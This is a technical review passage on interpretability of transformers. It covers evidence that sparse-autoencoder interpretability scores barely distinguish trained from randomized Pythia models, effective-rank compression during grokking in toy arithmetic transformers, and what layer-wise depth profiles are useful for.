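If high interpretability scores show that a model has learned meaningful features, a model with random weights should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that it often doesn't. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then did the same for several altered versions of each model:

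- the model at the start of training;
- a copy with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- a similar copy that kept the trained token vectors;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's initial vector, so that a word had no consistent representation.

For each autoencoder, a language model wrote explanations for 100 latents, then used each explanation to judge whether tokens in passages were highlighted correctly. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomized models overlapped across layers. Only the version with noise in place of words scored near chance. The gap between trained and randomized scores was wider in the smallest models.

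A random transformer can score well because different words enter it as different vectors, and its layers don't erase the differences. A latent that fires only on the word "the" is easy to explain and predict, but it requires no learning. To check for such latents, Heap and colleagues measured how each latent's activity is distributed over tokens. The entropy of this distribution is zero if the latent fires on only one token and log 8, or 2.08 nats, if it fires equally on eight.

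In the trained model, this entropy rose with depth, so later latents were less tied to single words. In the randomized models, it was generally lower, and latents did not become more complex with depth. This difference makes the depth profile better evidence of learned computation than the interpretability scores. But a high value doesn't mean that a latent represents an abstract concept. The version with noise in place of words had high entropy in all layers because its latents had no consistent tokens to respond to.

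The choice of random baseline also affected the results. On several measures, copies with random weights matched in magnitude to the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the model at initialization did. Heap and colleagues suspect that weight magnitude is responsible, since it controls how fast activations grow in the residual stream. A study that uses only one kind of untrained model could therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect of training.

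Random layers may add apparent sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed word vectors, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance, through a two-layer MLP with random weights. In both cases, a sparse autoencoder needed fewer active latents to reconstruct the outputs than to reconstruct the inputs with the same accuracy. If the same happens in a stack of layers, this kind of sparsity could rise with depth even in an untrained network.

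Heap and colleagues acknowledge that sparse autoencoders may still find real structure in trained models despite these results. They mention an earlier study of chess-playing transformers, in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. In text, a rare concept often coincides with a rare word, so a latent can look meaningful by detecting the word. But no single token identifies a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once.

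### Compression in a task with a known answer

Nobody has a complete account of a large language model's algorithm to compare with its depth profile. Small transformers trained on arithmetic avoid this difficulty. In *Understanding Residual Stream Compression, Expansion, and Complexity Through Erank*, an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth, Kang (2026) tracked effective rank in toy transformers on two tasks, retrieving the value for a given key and modular addition. In modular addition, the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number $p$. On a 12-hour clock, for instance, 9 + 5 = 2.

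Models trained on modular addition often grok, which means they first memorize their training examples and only much later start to solve new ones. During grokking, the later layers compressed the residual stream much more than the earlier layers did. Kang concludes that generalization coincides with compression in the late layers.

To test whether compression had to occur in a particular layer, Kang froze layer 0 so that training could not make it compress. The model still grokked, and the compression moved to later layers. Attention was largely sufficient for key-value retrieval, and a few blocks contributed most. Modular addition relied on both attention and MLPs, and no block stood out. Where compression appears in a profile therefore depends on the task and on which layers can be trained.

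The freezing experiment shows that compression in layer 0 is not necessary, but the model may still need compression in some layer, since compression appeared whenever the model grokked. One could test this by adding a penalty that keeps effective rank high in every layer. If the model still learned to add, compression would be a by-product, as it seemed to be in the network that Goldfeld and colleagues trained with orthogonal weights.

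Effective rank doesn't identify the algorithm either, but for modular addition one can check the algorithm separately. One way to add modulo $p$ is to represent each number as an angle and add the angles. All $p$ answers then lie on a circle, which spans two directions, whereas giving each answer its own perpendicular direction would take $p$ directions. A drop in effective rank is consistent with the circular representation, but a network that computes $a - b$ could use the same circle and have the same effective rank.

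A better test is to rotate the model's internal representation of $a$ by one step and check whether its answer increases by one for every pair of numbers. With $p = 100$ there are only 10,000 pairs, so the test can cover all of them. A network that computes $b - a$ would fail, because its answer would decrease by one.

### What profiles are useful for

A depth profile can show which layers to examine more closely, even if it doesn't establish the mechanism. Matrix entropy, effective rank and intrinsic dimension need no labels or further training, and researchers can compute them for every layer from the same inputs.

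Sharp changes in a depth profile are the easiest to use. The sudden drop in entropy in many decoders led researchers to the MLP that creates the massive activation. The fall in intrinsic dimension in Llama 3 8B marked the few layers in which the model's vectors stopped grouping by subject. Goldfeld and colleagues found a similar transition in a four-layer network for handwritten digits. The last two layers separated the digits after a single pass through the training data, while the first two did little to separate them.

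That transition showed up in the distances between vectors. It did not show up in the binned entropy of whole layers, because almost every image had a unique combination of bins, even with only two bins per unit. A transition in one measure is worth investigating even if another measure is flat.

Profiles can also reduce the number of layers one has to test when choosing a layer for an embedding or a classifier. A test on the task itself is still needed, because researchers disagree about whether the most compressed layers of a language model give the best embeddings or some of the worst.

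Skipping computation requires the least interpretation, because leaving out a ReLU unit whose output is exactly zero does not change the layer's output, whatever the unit represents. The share of zeros in each layer therefore shows where computation can be skipped, though the actual savings depend on the hardware. Skipping activations that are only close to zero requires a test of accuracy, like the one for critical sparsity.

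Removing a layer just because the profile is flat there is risky. The layer could swap the vectors of two groups of inputs, reversing the model's answers, without changing entropy, effective rank or intrinsic dimension. Researchers can test whether the model needs the layer by bypassing it and measuring how much worse the predictions become.
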